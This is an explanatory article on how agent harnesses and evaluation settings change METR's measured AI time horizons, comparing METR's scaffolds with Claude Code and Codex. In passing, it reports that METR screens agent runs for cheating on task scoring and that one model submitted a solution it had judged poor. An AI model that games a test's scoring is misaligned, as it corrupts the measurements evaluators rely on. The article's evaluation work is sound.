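# How the Agent Harness Changes Measured AI Time Horizons: Evaluation Scaffolds and Commercial Agents Compared

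## What a time horizon measures and what a harness does

An AI agent's time horizon is the task length at which its predicted success rate equals a chosen value, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs to complete the task. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours should succeed about half the time on tasks that take such a person two hours. METR, a research non-profit that tests AI systems, developed the measure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) used it to show that the horizons of leading systems had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The paper's chart of this trend has since appeared in newspapers, forecasts and campaigns to slow AI down.

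A time horizon is measured on a model together with the software that runs it, though people usually quote it as a property of the model, as in "GPT-5 has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes". A language model only takes in and produces text. To fix a bug or train a classifier, it needs other software to pass it the task, run the commands it writes, return the results and eventually end the run. This software is called the harness, or scaffold. METR publishes horizons for models running in a harness of its choice, while programmers use the same models inside commercial products such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A horizon measured in one harness may not hold in another, and the size of the difference in hours depends as much on how the horizon is calculated as on the harness.

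### Estimating a horizon

To estimate a time horizon, METR first pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to do tasks while being timed. They have about five years of relevant experience on average. Kwa and colleagues drew on more than 800 such attempts, totaling 2,529 hours. The easiest tasks, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script, take seconds. The hard ones, such as writing custom code for graphics chips to speed up a program that tests trading strategies, take a working day.

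A task's length is the geometric mean of the times people took in successful attempts. In AXRP's *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview with one of the paper's co-authors, Rein explained that completion times spread out logarithmically, so one very slow person could dominate an ordinary average. Tasks with no usable human time get an expert's estimate instead. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that this applies to 29% of the 228 tasks in the suite METR used until spring 2026.

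The people timed on each task are new to it. Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's internal coding tasks to both outside contractors and the staff who maintained the code, and the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. So a "two-hour task" takes a competent newcomer two hours, but may take someone who knows the project ten minutes.

Next the agent attempts the same tasks, typically six to eight times each, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a failure. The agent's running time is not used to calculate the time horizon. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes agents as typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works unattended for two hours.

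A logistic curve then relates the agent's success to human time:

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a human needs for a task, and p(t) is the predicted chance that the agent succeeds. When t equals h, t/h is 1 and p(t) is one half, so h is the 50% horizon. The parameter β sets the steepness of the curve: the larger it is, the narrower the range of task lengths over which success falls from near certain to near zero. For each agent, METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely. It weights each task by one over the square root of the number of tasks in its family of similar tasks, so a task from a larger family counts for less.

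Nobody measures the 80% horizon separately. It follows from the same two numbers. Setting p(t) to 0.8 gives 1 + (t/h)^β = 1.25, hence (t/h)^β = 1/4, hence

80% horizon = h(1/4)^(1/β)

Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. If the factor is five, then 4^(1/β) = 5 and β is about 0.86. GPT-5 is close to that. In *tdko's Shortform*, tdo (2025) relayed METR's figures of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, which imply a β of about 0.8. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, has a much flatter curve. Its 50% horizon was about 12 hours and its 80% horizon only about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies a β near 0.6. The 12-hour figure is uncertain, and Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours.

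Much of the criticism of time horizons is about the estimates of how long tasks take people, which matters less for comparisons between harnesses. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, calculated that a systematic error as large as the spread between individual people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But if every task length is wrong by the same factor, the horizons in both harnesses are wrong by that factor too, so their ratio does not change.

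### One run on one task

The munge_data task in the suite takes a person 56 minutes. The job is to work out conversion rules from example files and write a Python script that converts data from one format to another. Harnesses differ in the details, but a run goes roughly like this.

The harness opens a computing environment that holds the files and sends the model a first prompt containing general instructions, the task text and a list of tools. A tool is an action the harness will carry out on request, such as running a command, editing a file or submitting an answer. The model might reply with a request to list the files. The harness recognises the request, runs the command, adds the output to the transcript and sends the transcript, which is the model's only record of the run, back for the next step. In later steps, the model prints the example files, drafts a script, tries it on the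 examples, gets an error and edits the script.

Each step makes the transcript longer, and at some point the harness has to manage it. If the agent prints a file of thousands of lines, the harness may pass only the first few hundred to the model. If the one example with an odd conversion rule comes after the cut, the model may never see that rule. There is also a hard limit, the context window, on how much text a model can take into account at once. As the transcript nears this limit, the harness can end the run or make room by compaction, which means shortening or summarising the earlier parts. If the summary keeps the script but drops a rule the model had already worked out, the agent may need a few extra steps or fail the task. Some harnesses also start subagents, which are separate model calls that do part of the work, such as reading a pile of files, and return only the result. An agent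 may finish a 56-minute task before any of this happens, but it is much more likely to matter on a task that takes a person ten hours.

A run can end when the model calls the submission tool, and the scorer then checks the answer. It can also end when the agent uses up its token budget, which limits how much text it can read and write on one task. Tokens are the word fragments in which models process text. If the model sends a message without a tool call, one harness may end the run, while another prompts the model to continue.

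That last choice matters because models do stop too early. Kwa and colleagues classified 32 failed runs by o1, an OpenAI reasoning model, and attributed half to premature abandonment. In 31 runs by an older GPT-4, the most common failure was repeating an action that had already failed, which happened in 12 cases. A harness could plausibly reduce both problems by requiring a check before it accepts a submission or by flagging a repeated command. It would probably help less with the seven o1 failures that came from bad reasoning or mental arithmetic, though it could provide a calculator.

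A time horizon belongs to an agent, which Kwa and colleagues define as a model plus a scaffold. "GPT-5's horizon" is shorthand for the horizon of GPT-5 in a certain harness under certain limits. Even GPT-2, which predates tool use, needed some procedure to turn its output into an answer. For multiple-choice questions, Rein mentioned comparing the probabilities that the model assigns to each choice, but could not recall which method the paper had used and thought several were reasonable. Most later models ran in a single METR scaffold, with slight changes for o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

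### From percentage points to hours

Comparisons of harnesses usually come as success rates: this one solved 58% of the tasks, that one 50%. Turning such a gap into hours takes one step of algebra with odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. By the formula above, an agent's odds on a task of length t are (h/t)^β. Suppose that a better harness multiplies the odds by the same number k at every task length, which is the same as adding a constant to the log-odds. The new odds are

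k(h/t)^β = (h·k^(1/β) / t)^β

This is the old curve with h·k^(1/β) in place of h. The curve shifts along the time axis without changing shape, so every horizon, including the 50% and 80% horizons, grows by a factor of k^(1/β).

With β = 0.86, a harness change that lifts success on tasks at the horizon from 50% to 58% raises the odds from 1 to 1.38 and multiplies the horizon by 1.38^(1/0.86), or about 1.5. A two-hour horizon becomes nearly three hours. A rise from 50% to 65% multiplies the odds by 1.86 and roughly doubles the horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the eight-point gain, which looks modest on a benchmark, lengthens the horizon as much as nearly four months of AI progress.

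The exchange rate depends on the steepness of the curve:

| Agent | 50% horizon ÷ 80% horizon | β | Growth in horizon, 50% → 58% | Growth in horizon, 50% → 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worked example | 5 | 0.86 | 1.45× | 2.05× |
| GPT-5 | 5.5 | 0.81 | 1.49× | 2.14× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10.3 | 0.59 | 1.72× | 2.83× |

When the curve is as flat as Opus 4.6's, a small difference in success rate produces a large difference in the time horizon. Each percentage point also changes the horizon more when the success rate is further from 50%. Going from 80% to 85% multiplies the odds of success by 1.42, which lengthens the horizon about as much as an eight-point gain from 50%.

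An average score over a whole benchmark needs a different conversion, because it includes tasks so easy or so hard that no harness changes the outcome. If the tasks are spread evenly over the logarithm of human time, and the horizon lies well inside their range, the gap in average score is the logarithm of the ratio of the two horizons divided by the logarithm of the ratio of the longest task to the shortest. On a suite running from one minute to thirty hours, doubling the horizon raises the average by about nine points, whatever the value of β. This is a rule of thumb, since real suites spread their tasks less evenly, but a small gap in average score can correspond to a large gap in horizon.

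A 50% success rate can combine tasks that a model always passes with tasks it always fails. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI systems. Repeated attempts at a task all had the same result in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the attempts were independent. An eight-point gain from a new harness therefore likely includes some tasks that the agent mostly failed before and mostly passes now, and the size of the gain will depend on which tasks near the horizon are in the suite.

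### When the shift is not equal

The conversion assumes that a harness improves the odds of success equally at all task lengths. Compaction is an exception, since it does nothing until the transcript nears the context limit. An agent with a two-hour horizon might get a new harness that doubles its odds on tasks longer than four hours and changes nothing on shorter ones. It would still succeed on half of two-hour tasks. But the curve has only two parameters and is fitted to every task, so the extra successes on long tasks would flatten it and usually raise the reported 50% horizon. The 80% horizon could even fall, although the agent is no worse at any task. METR (2026), in a January note on the limits of the measure, warns of this effect when an agent improves on hard tasks.

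Preventing failures on short tasks can lower the 50% horizon. In a March note on modelling assumptions, METR (2026) took the results of Opus 4.6 and changed every failure on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, much as a harness that prevented careless slips would. The 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. A steep logistic curve allows almost no failures on very short tasks, so an agent that passes 90% of them where the curve predicts 99.9% forces a flatter fit, which overestimates the 50% horizon and underestimates the 80% horizon. Removing the slips makes the curve steeper again. METR saw a substantial drop only for Opus 4.6, whose horizon was closest to the end of the suite, which has no tasks longer than 30 hours to constrain the curve. Still, a strictly better harness could in principle produce a shorter 50% horizon, which is a good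 reason to ask for success rates by task length when comparing two harnesses.

Results far from the 50% point can also move the published number in more ordinary cases. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, succeeded on close to 60% of attempts at tasks of one to two hours, yet its reported horizon was 59 minutes because it failed every attempt at tasks of two to four hours. A harness that helped it complete a few of those longer tasks would have lengthened the horizon without changing anything for a user with a 90-minute job.

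Equal ratios of human time also don't correspond to equal increases in difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian refitted METR's data with a flexible curve instead of a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. In their fit, difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes and climbs fairly steadily elsewhere. Within that flat range, a small gain in the odds of success lengthens the horizon a lot, so getting from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. If a harness tripled an older agent's horizon from 5 minutes to 15, we shouldn't expect it to triple a horizon of 5 hours.

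Nguyen and Fithian see no reason for the steady climb to continue on tasks longer than those in the old suite. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented METR's newest measurements in November. The update adds tasks with far longer estimated human times, as well as more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

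### Best case, test result and everyday use

People arguing about time horizons often conflate three questions. The first is what a model could do at best, given the harness, prompts, tools and budget that suit it most. Getting a model to show its full ability is called elicitation. People who assess dangerous capabilities care about this upper limit because someone may build a better harness after the tests are over. No test can establish the limit. A test can only show that the model can do at least as much as it did, since a poor result may only mean that the evaluator chose the wrong setup.

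A published horizon measures only how the model did in the evaluator's setup, after some elicitation on a small set of practice tasks and within a limit on tokens and time. A programmer who pays for Claude Code or Codex wants to know how the model will do in that product, on their own code, at a price they accept and with a person there to step in. The published horizon could overstate that performance if the test allowed more tokens than a customer would pay for, or understate it if the product's maker has tuned the harness to its own model.

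*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares extrapolated METR horizons with data from OpenAI and Google on their own internal work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam takes this as evidence that real work is far messier than benchmarks, which may well be right. But the comparison can't isolate the harness's effect, because the tasks differ too and the METR figures are themselves estimates derived from a separate index of benchmark scores. Under the formula with β at 0.86, a harness would have to raise success from 50% to about 95% on the same tasks to lengthen a horizon 33-fold. Measuring the harness's contribution requires a test that changes only the harness and keeps the model and tasks the same.

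## The settings behind published horizons and those of commercial agents

METR's harnesses differ from Claude Code and Codex in about a dozen ways. Some of these differences should favor the commercial agents and others METR's harnesses, so a list of them isn't enough to tell which harness gives the longer horizon, though it helps identify what to examine.

### How METR sets up a measurement

METR chooses a harness separately for each model, following steps described on its horizon page as of September 2026. Staff first connect to the model and learn how it behaves, which for an unreleased model can mean debugging an unfamiliar interface. They then try it on a small development set of tasks. During this stage they pick a harness from candidates that include ReAct, Triframe, Claude Code and Codex, and adjust it to remove failures caused by the software rather than the model.

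METR runs the larger test set only after comparing harnesses on a small development set. Keeping the two sets apart stops METR from tuning a harness to the tasks used to measure the horizon. However, the development set is too small to show with much confidence which of two similar harnesses is better.

The agent makes six independent runs at each task in the test set, roughly 1,000 runs in all. These would in theory take about a day, but the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing, and the whole process, including human review of runs flagged for cheating, usually takes at least one to two weeks.

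Each run has a time limit and a token budget, and the budget varies by model. METR allowed 8 million tokens per task for Claude Opus 4.5, 16 million for GPT-5 and 32 million for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI coding model from late 2025. The model rereads the transcript at every step, so these budgets run out sooner than their size suggests. If each step adds 2,000 tokens and the harness never shortens the transcript, the hundredth step reads 200,000 tokens, and the first hundred steps together read about 10 million. At that rate, 8 million tokens last for about 90 steps and 32 million for about 180, so quadrupling the budget only doubles the number of steps.

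Part of the 32 million tokens also compensated for a technical change. In its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR explained that the model's interface did not allow requesting several alternative replies at once, so the harness used more tokens for each action.

After the runs, METR checks whether the token budget was large enough. It recalculates the horizon at a series of lower token limits, counting runs still unfinished at each limit as failures. If the curve levels off well before the full budget, more tokens would probably have added little. Some curves jump at the end because the harness reminds an agent to submit when its tokens are nearly gone. However, an agent that habitually submits too early will also produce a level curve, even if it would have benefited from more tokens in a harness that made it keep testing its work.

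### How ReAct and Triframe choose an action

METR has made most of its horizon measurements with two harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model requests one action, receives the result and then requests the next, as in the munge_data run described earlier.

Triframe makes several model calls before every action. Suppose that the agent's draft script for munge_data has just produced an error. The next step would go something like this:

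1. An adviser, which is a separate call to a model, suggests a strategy, such as looking for a misread date format before rewriting anything.
2. Several actors, running in parallel, each propose a concrete action. One proposes printing the line that caused the error, another proposes editing the script.
3. Several raters, also in parallel, compare the proposals.
4. The harness executes only the proposal with the highest rating, and the cycle starts again with the result.

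This could lengthen the horizon by catching mistakes before they do damage. An agent with a 2% chance of a fatal mistake at each step has an even chance of getting through 34 steps. If the raters screen out half of those mistakes, that rises to 69 steps, about doubling the length of job the agent can manage. The real gain is surely smaller, because agents often notice and repair their own errors, and a rater may share the actors' blind spots. Nguyen and Fithian found that repeated attempts at a task usually end the same way, which suggests that many failures come from shared blind spots that more proposals from the same model won't fix.

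The extra calls also use up the token budget. With the same 2,000 tokens per step and a budget of 16 million, an agent that makes one call per action gets about 126 actions. If each action takes six calls and every call reads the whole transcript, it gets about 51. Whether better choices make up for fewer actions seems to depend on the model. In preliminary measurements, GPT-5 did better with Triframe, which METR originally built for o1-preview, and Opus 4.5 did better with ReAct.

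### How Claude Code and Codex differ

Codex works much like ReAct. In a note comparing the four harnesses, METR describes Codex as a simple loop that takes one action after another, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. Claude Code's main agent also runs in a simple loop, but it can start subagents at any point to search a codebase or plan its next steps. Both products have much more elaborate prompts than METR's harnesses. Anthropic and OpenAI have also optimised these products for their own models, while METR has not tuned ReAct or Triframe to any one company's models.

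That tuning is the main reason to expect a longer horizon from a commercial harness. A model trained with a certain editing tool should make fewer mistakes when using it. But companies tune their products for customers, who mostly work interactively, checking on the agent and correcting it. Several components of a harness could also have opposing effects on the horizon. METR's direct tests, which the next section covers, found no clear advantage for either product.

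Claude Code's loop continues until the model replies without calling a tool, according to Anthropic's *How the agent loop works*, as of September 2026. This works well when a person is present, since the reply is usually a report or a question and the person can type what should happen next. When nobody is there, the reply ends the run. GPT-5 in Codex ended many of METR's runs with a short report and an offer, such as "If you want, I can also commit these changes to git," although no user was there to answer. This does no harm if the work is finished, but an agent that offers to check the remaining cases instead of checking them could fail the task. METR expected that extra prompting against giving up early would make agents in both Claude Code and Codex moderately better at its tasks.

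**Questions.** Claude Code also has a tool for asking the user a question. In everyday work it should lengthen the horizon, because one answer can save an agent hours of work on the wrong interpretation. In an unattended test nobody is there to answer, so the tool cannot help and may hurt. When METR reviewed failed runs by an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, it found seven problematic tasks in its suite. Some were ambiguous, which a user could have cleared up in a sentence, and others assumed abilities that the agent's setup lacked. Leaving out all seven raised the model's horizon from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. That increase is too large a correction, because METR looked for faults only among failed runs.

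**Permission prompts.** In Claude Code's manual mode, the user approves each file edit and shell command. As of November 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* also describes an automatic mode, in which a classifier reviews most actions and blocks risky ones without asking the user. Recent versions start interactive terminal sessions in this mode. Waiting for approval doesn't shorten a time horizon, because the horizon doesn't depend on how long the agent runs. A person who rejects a bad command may keep the run from failing.

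The harness's permission settings can cause problems when an evaluator runs it unattended. Anthropic offers Claude Code's loop as a package that other programs can embed. In the package's default mode, the model can use a tool that the developer has not approved in advance only if the developer's program allows it. If the program has no way to respond, the harness refuses the request. The model then typically tries something else or reports that it can't proceed. An evaluator who overlooked this setting could measure a much shorter horizon than the product can achieve.

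**To-do lists.** Both products prompt the model to keep a to-do list on long tasks, which should help it keep track of a step planned fifty actions earlier. A list can also keep the agent following a bad plan. In one METR run in Claude Code, Opus 4.5 identified its solution as poor at the last of four steps but submitted it anyway. By September 2026, Claude Code had made its task-tracking tools opt-in for some models. Results from Claude Code therefore need a version number and a date, just as results from a model do.

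A subagent in Claude Code works in its own context window, so the main agent can learn what it needs from forty files without filling its own context with them. This could help considerably on a long task, as long as the subagent's summary includes the details that turn out to be important. Triframe's extra calls help choose the next action, whereas a subagent takes over part of the work.

**Long prompts.** The core instructions take up only about 2% of the context window (4,200 of 200,000 tokens) in a simulated session in Anthropic's *Explore the context window*, as of May 2026. Rereading them over 100 steps would use 420,000 tokens, about 5% of an 8-million-token budget. The content of the instructions probably matters more than their length. An instruction to run the tests after every edit could prevent many failures, while encouragement to check in with the user could cause some.

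**Compaction.** Claude Code automatically compacts the conversation into a summary as the context window fills up. The summary keeps the user's requests and key pieces of code, but Anthropic warns that detailed instructions from early in the conversation may be lost. In a horizon test, those instructions are the task itself. Anthropic recommends putting lasting rules in CLAUDE.md, a file that Claude Code loads in every session. Regular users can do this, but an evaluator who only pastes the task into the prompt doesn't have that safeguard.

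**Memory.** Claude Code also saves notes as it works, such as the user's preferences, and loads up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of them at the start of each session. METR's six runs are independent, so an agent remembers nothing from previous attempts. Memory could make a large difference in everyday use, since good notes could give an agent some of the advantage that METR's own staff had over contractors new to the code. Stale or wrong notes would make the agent perform worse. Measuring a horizon with empty memory files leaves out both effects.

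**Access.** When a user starts Claude Code in a project, it can read the project's files and recent change history, run any command that the user could run, and search the web. METR's tasks are self-contained, and METR generally gives agents the same instructions and resources as the people it times. A real project often contains useful examples, such as an earlier fix for a similar bug, and a web search can find the documentation for an obscure library. But real projects are also bigger and messier than test environments, and an agent can fill its context with irrelevant files. The net effect could be a longer or shorter horizon, and running Claude Code on METR's tasks can't measure it because those tasks don't include the user's project.

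The embedded version of Claude Code has no default limit on steps or cost, though a developer can cap either. It can therefore in principle run longer than a METR evaluation, but the customer may stop paying long before it reaches 8 million tokens. Claude Code also offers up to five levels of reasoning effort, from "low" to "max", and higher levels use more tokens at each step. If the user doesn't choose one, the model's default applies. Two people who run the same model in the same harness at different levels may well get different horizons.

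The remaining features probably matter less:

| Feature of Claude Code | How it could lengthen the horizon | How it could shorten the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Separate tools for searching and editing files | Fewer slips than with long shell commands | Failed edits, if the model is used to another format |
| Reading several files at once | Fewer steps to get to know a project | Context fills up sooner |
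| Snapshots of files before each edit | A user can undo a bad change and redirect the agent | None likely |
| Connections to outside services | Access to data that the task needs | More tools to choose from, and more ways to fail |

### The November 2026 update

Many of these components matter more as tasks get longer, and the tasks that models can finish have become much longer. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays The Information's account of results that Kinniment and colleagues published for METR in November. Recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a work week, and the length of the tasks they can finish doubles about every 3.6 months.

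METR's previous suite, which lacked the longest of the new tasks, could not have supported such a figure. When METR (2026) announced that suite in January, it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or longer from 14 to 31, out of 228. By May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

A doubling time of 3.6 months means roughly tenfold growth a year, compared with a little over threefold when horizons doubled every seven months. The eight-point gain in the earlier example equalled nearly four months of progress at the old pace, but equals only about two at the new one. A harness effect of a given size therefore distorts forecast dates less than it used to, though a user with a 40-hour job benefits from it just as much.

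The harness effect may grow as horizons lengthen, however. A task that takes a person a week will often outgrow the context window, so the agent will depend on compaction, subagents or notes in files to keep track of its work. Features that made little difference when horizons were two hours could make a large difference now. Results from 2025 don't show whether they do, because they come from models with horizons of a few hours.

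METR also added tasks that call for judgment. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and that its staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A file-editing tool or a longer budget seems unlikely to fix these weaknesses. A person steering a commercial agent could supply some of the missing judgment, but the result would then measure the person and the agent together.

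### What system cards disclose

Developers publish reports called system cards alongside new models, describing their own tests and some outside ones. Anthropic's cards for several 2026 models include summaries by METR. Anthropic could review and edit these summaries, and METR approved the final wording. The summaries show how far testing before release has moved from the full horizon procedure.

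In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to set a quick upper bound on the model's abilities. The model solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier evaluations, and METR could not set a bound without more hard tasks.

METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 mainly from background trends and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a staff member. It also ran a small number of its own tests during ten business days of access. METR (2026) had the same length of access to Claude Opus 5.5 and used five tasks. One was Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, a constrained version of a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. METR (2026) judged in September that Claude Mythos 5.2 was a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable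 answers, and published its observations in November. It based this judgment primarily on Budget NanoGPT Speedrun and on information from Anthropic.

All four summaries describe METR's access as "API access", meaning that METR's software sent requests directly to the model. The term doesn't specify the harness, since METR can run the same model this way in ReAct, Triframe or Claude Code, with any budget and at any level of effort. The choice of harness also matters more with five tasks than with 228, because its good and bad effects on individual tasks roughly cancel out across a large suite but can't do so on a single speedrun.

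METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max is a good example of fuller disclosure. It gives the token budget and the reason for it, the number of runs that METR rescored for cheating, and the other harnesses that METR tried, which for infrastructure reasons it could not run on exactly the same tasks. The report does not name the main harness, however, and describes it only as METR's default for long tasks. It also shows how little time an outside evaluator may have. METR received the final version of the model on November 7, 2025, and learned on November 12 that a bug might have affected its results. It produced the main results after that notice and sent OpenAI a draft on November 14.

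METR had so little time that it had to rely on OpenAI to point out any better setup. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to "drastically improve performance". METR did not verify this. Even if the assurance is true, OpenAI might not have considered a harness that lengthened the time horizon by 50% a drastic improvement.

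## Direct tests: the same model's horizon in both kinds of harness

In February 2026, METR compared its own harnesses with Claude Code and Codex and found no clear difference in time horizon. It kept the model and the tasks the same, so this is the most direct evidence on what a commercial harness adds. But the estimates are so imprecise that a commercial harness could have lengthened the horizon by half without METR detecting it.

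### Claude Code and Codex against METR's harnesses

METR had already measured the horizons of Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. To compare harnesses, it ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex on its new suite of 228 tasks. Opus 4.5 had a budget of 8 million tokens per task in both of its harnesses, and GPT-5 had 16 million in both of its own.

METR then compared the horizons across bootstrap samples, which are random re-drawings of the tasks and runs. Each sample leaves out some tasks and counts others more than once, so the fitted horizon varies slightly. By the usual standard, a difference is significant if one harness gives the longer horizon in at least 97.5% of samples. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of samples, so neither had a clear advantage. Codex beat Triframe in only 14.5%. The GPT-5 result therefore favors Triframe, METR's harness, in about 85% of samples, which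 is well short of significance.

That result may reflect the strength of Triframe more than any weakness in Codex. Codex works much like ReAct, and in METR's preliminary measurements GPT-5 also did worse in ReAct than in Triframe. For both models, METR compared the commercial harness with whichever of its own two harnesses worked better for that model. This is the right way to judge whether published horizons understate what a product can do. To find out whether Codex improves on a plain loop, METR would have to compare GPT-5 in Codex with GPT-5 in ReAct.

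METR tested modified versions of the products. It used versions from inspect_swe, a package that runs commercial coding agents inside METR's evaluation software, and made two changes. It added messages telling the agent how much of its token budget was left, and made the software retry requests to the model that timed out. The messages should help an agent pace itself under a hard limit, but METR had to leave them out for one of the 69 task families in the largest part of the suite because of a scoring problem.

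METR also checked whether its versions of the products were broken by reading transcripts from tasks on which Claude Code or Codex did much worse than METR's own harness. In some cases the scoring code had rejected correct answers because they contained spaces or line breaks, and METR rescored those runs. METR didn't describe a similar search for tasks on which ReAct or Triframe did suspiciously badly, so this check probably favored the products, but they still didn't do better. METR also used a language model to scan all the runs for cheating and reviewed the flagged ones by hand.

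A token budget that was too small could have lowered the horizons measured in the commercial products. The horizon of Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising near the 8-million-token limit, so METR measured it again with 32 million tokens. The preliminary result barely changed. METR did not report a similar rerun for Codex.

The transcripts contained the mistakes described earlier, such as GPT-5 offering to do more work for a user who wasn't there. In several runs of a task that limits how many times the agent can query a function, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code also wasted most of its queries on a script that didn't print the results. Claude Code's prompts may have encouraged this, but METR did not report how often Opus 4.5 made the same mistake in ReAct.

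METR called its versions of the products "rough around the edges" and expected a moderate improvement from extra prompting. If that improvement raised the success rate on tasks at the horizon from 50% to 55%, the horizon would grow by about a quarter.

Another reason for caution about Codex is that METR tested it with GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, OpenAI's version for coding agents, to allow a direct comparison with Triframe. METR thought it plausible that GPT-5-Codex was much better at using Codex. It doubted that this would more than double the horizon, but even a much smaller gain would matter to a customer.

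METR had earlier run smaller trials of Claude Code, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in April 2025 and later with Claude Opus 4, and of Codex, for its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It saw no major improvements over its own harnesses in any of them. The Codex trial is the most relevant to the worry about GPT-5-Codex, because GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was also built for coding agents. It's weak evidence, though, because METR's account of the comparison gives no figures for any of these trials.

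### The move from Vivaria to Inspect

METR's change of evaluation software is a second test of the same kind, though without a commercial product. In January 2026, METR announced that it was replacing Vivaria, which it had built in 2023, with Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute. The move also changed the harness and its prompts. In Vivaria, METR had mostly used Triframe and Modular, a harness very similar to ReAct.

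METR measured five models with both sets of software on its old suite of 170 tasks:

| Model | Horizon in Vivaria, minutes (95% interval) | Horizon in Inspect, minutes (95% interval) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 (4.2–18.1) | 6.0 (2.8–12.4) | −35% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (29–94) | 59 (27–114) | +5% |
| o3 | 94 (49–171) | 78 (39–150) | −17% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 (56–247) | 164 (71–437) | +34% |
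| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (104–1,285) | 270 (106–1,258) | −7% |

The two intervals for each model overlap heavily, but when METR compared each model's scores task by task, GPT-4o and o3 scored significantly higher in Vivaria. If the software made no difference, two or more of five such tests would be significant only about 2% of the time. METR took this as reasonable evidence that the two models were somewhat sensitive to the harness, including its prompts, but did not know why they scored higher in Vivaria. The average score was higher in Vivaria on 51 tasks and in Inspect on 31, and METR found no pattern in the tasks with the largest differences.

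So overlapping intervals don't show that two harnesses are equally good. Much of each interval's width comes from uncertainty about which tasks are in the suite. Comparing the harnesses task by task removes that uncertainty, because both were run on the same tasks.

The size of a change in the horizon is also a poor guide to whether the harness mattered. Sonnet 4.5's horizon grew by a third without a significant change in its scores, while o3's shrank by only a sixth even though its scores changed significantly. GPT-4o's 35% drop probably exaggerates its loss of ability, because both of its horizons lie in the flat range that Nguyen and Fithian found between 2 and 30 minutes, where a small loss of ability shortens the horizon a lot.

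METR changed its tasks at the same time as its software, so the horizons on its chart moved for two reasons. It added 73 tasks, removed 15 and updated 53. For three models, it published horizons for every combination of tasks and software, which makes it possible to separate the two effects:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New tasks, Vivaria | New tasks, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
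| GPT-4o | 9.2 min | 6.0 min | 6 min | 5 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 59 min | 56 min | 57 min |
| o3 | 94 min | 78 min | 116 min | 119 min |

For o3, the new tasks lengthened the horizon by 23% in Vivaria and 53% in Inspect. Moving from Vivaria to Inspect shortened it by 17% on the old tasks but lengthened it by 3% on the new ones. The drop on the old tasks may have depended on tasks that METR later fixed or removed, some of which had confusing descriptions or faulty scoring, or it may have been partly luck.

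Opus 4.5's horizon on METR's chart rose from 289 minutes to 320 after METR changed both its software and its tasks. The new software, Inspect, lowered the horizon to 270 minutes on the old tasks, and the new tasks then more than reversed that drop. GPT-5's horizon rose much more, from 138 minutes to 214, but METR published no Inspect result for GPT-5 on the old tasks, so we can't tell how much of that 55% increase came from the tasks and how much from the software. Across all the models it re-measured, METR attributes the changes mainly to the tasks and to random variation between runs.

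### What "no significant difference" can exclude

Every horizon estimate has a wide margin of error, historically about a factor of two in each direction. In his January note on the limits of the measure, Thomas Kwa of METR wrote that he had no idea whether Opus 4.5's "true" horizon was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Comparisons between models are somewhat more precise, because models tend to succeed and fail on the same tasks, but Kwa saw little point in asking whether one model was 10% or 20% ahead of another. A harness effect of 10% or 20% would be just as hard to detect.

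The precision of the February comparison depends on how METR drew its bootstrap samples. For published horizons, METR draws them separately for each model. It did not say whether Claude Code and ReAct shared samples. If they didn't, a sample for Claude Code might contain mostly easy tasks while the matching sample for ReAct contained mostly hard ones, which would add a lot of noise unrelated to the harness.

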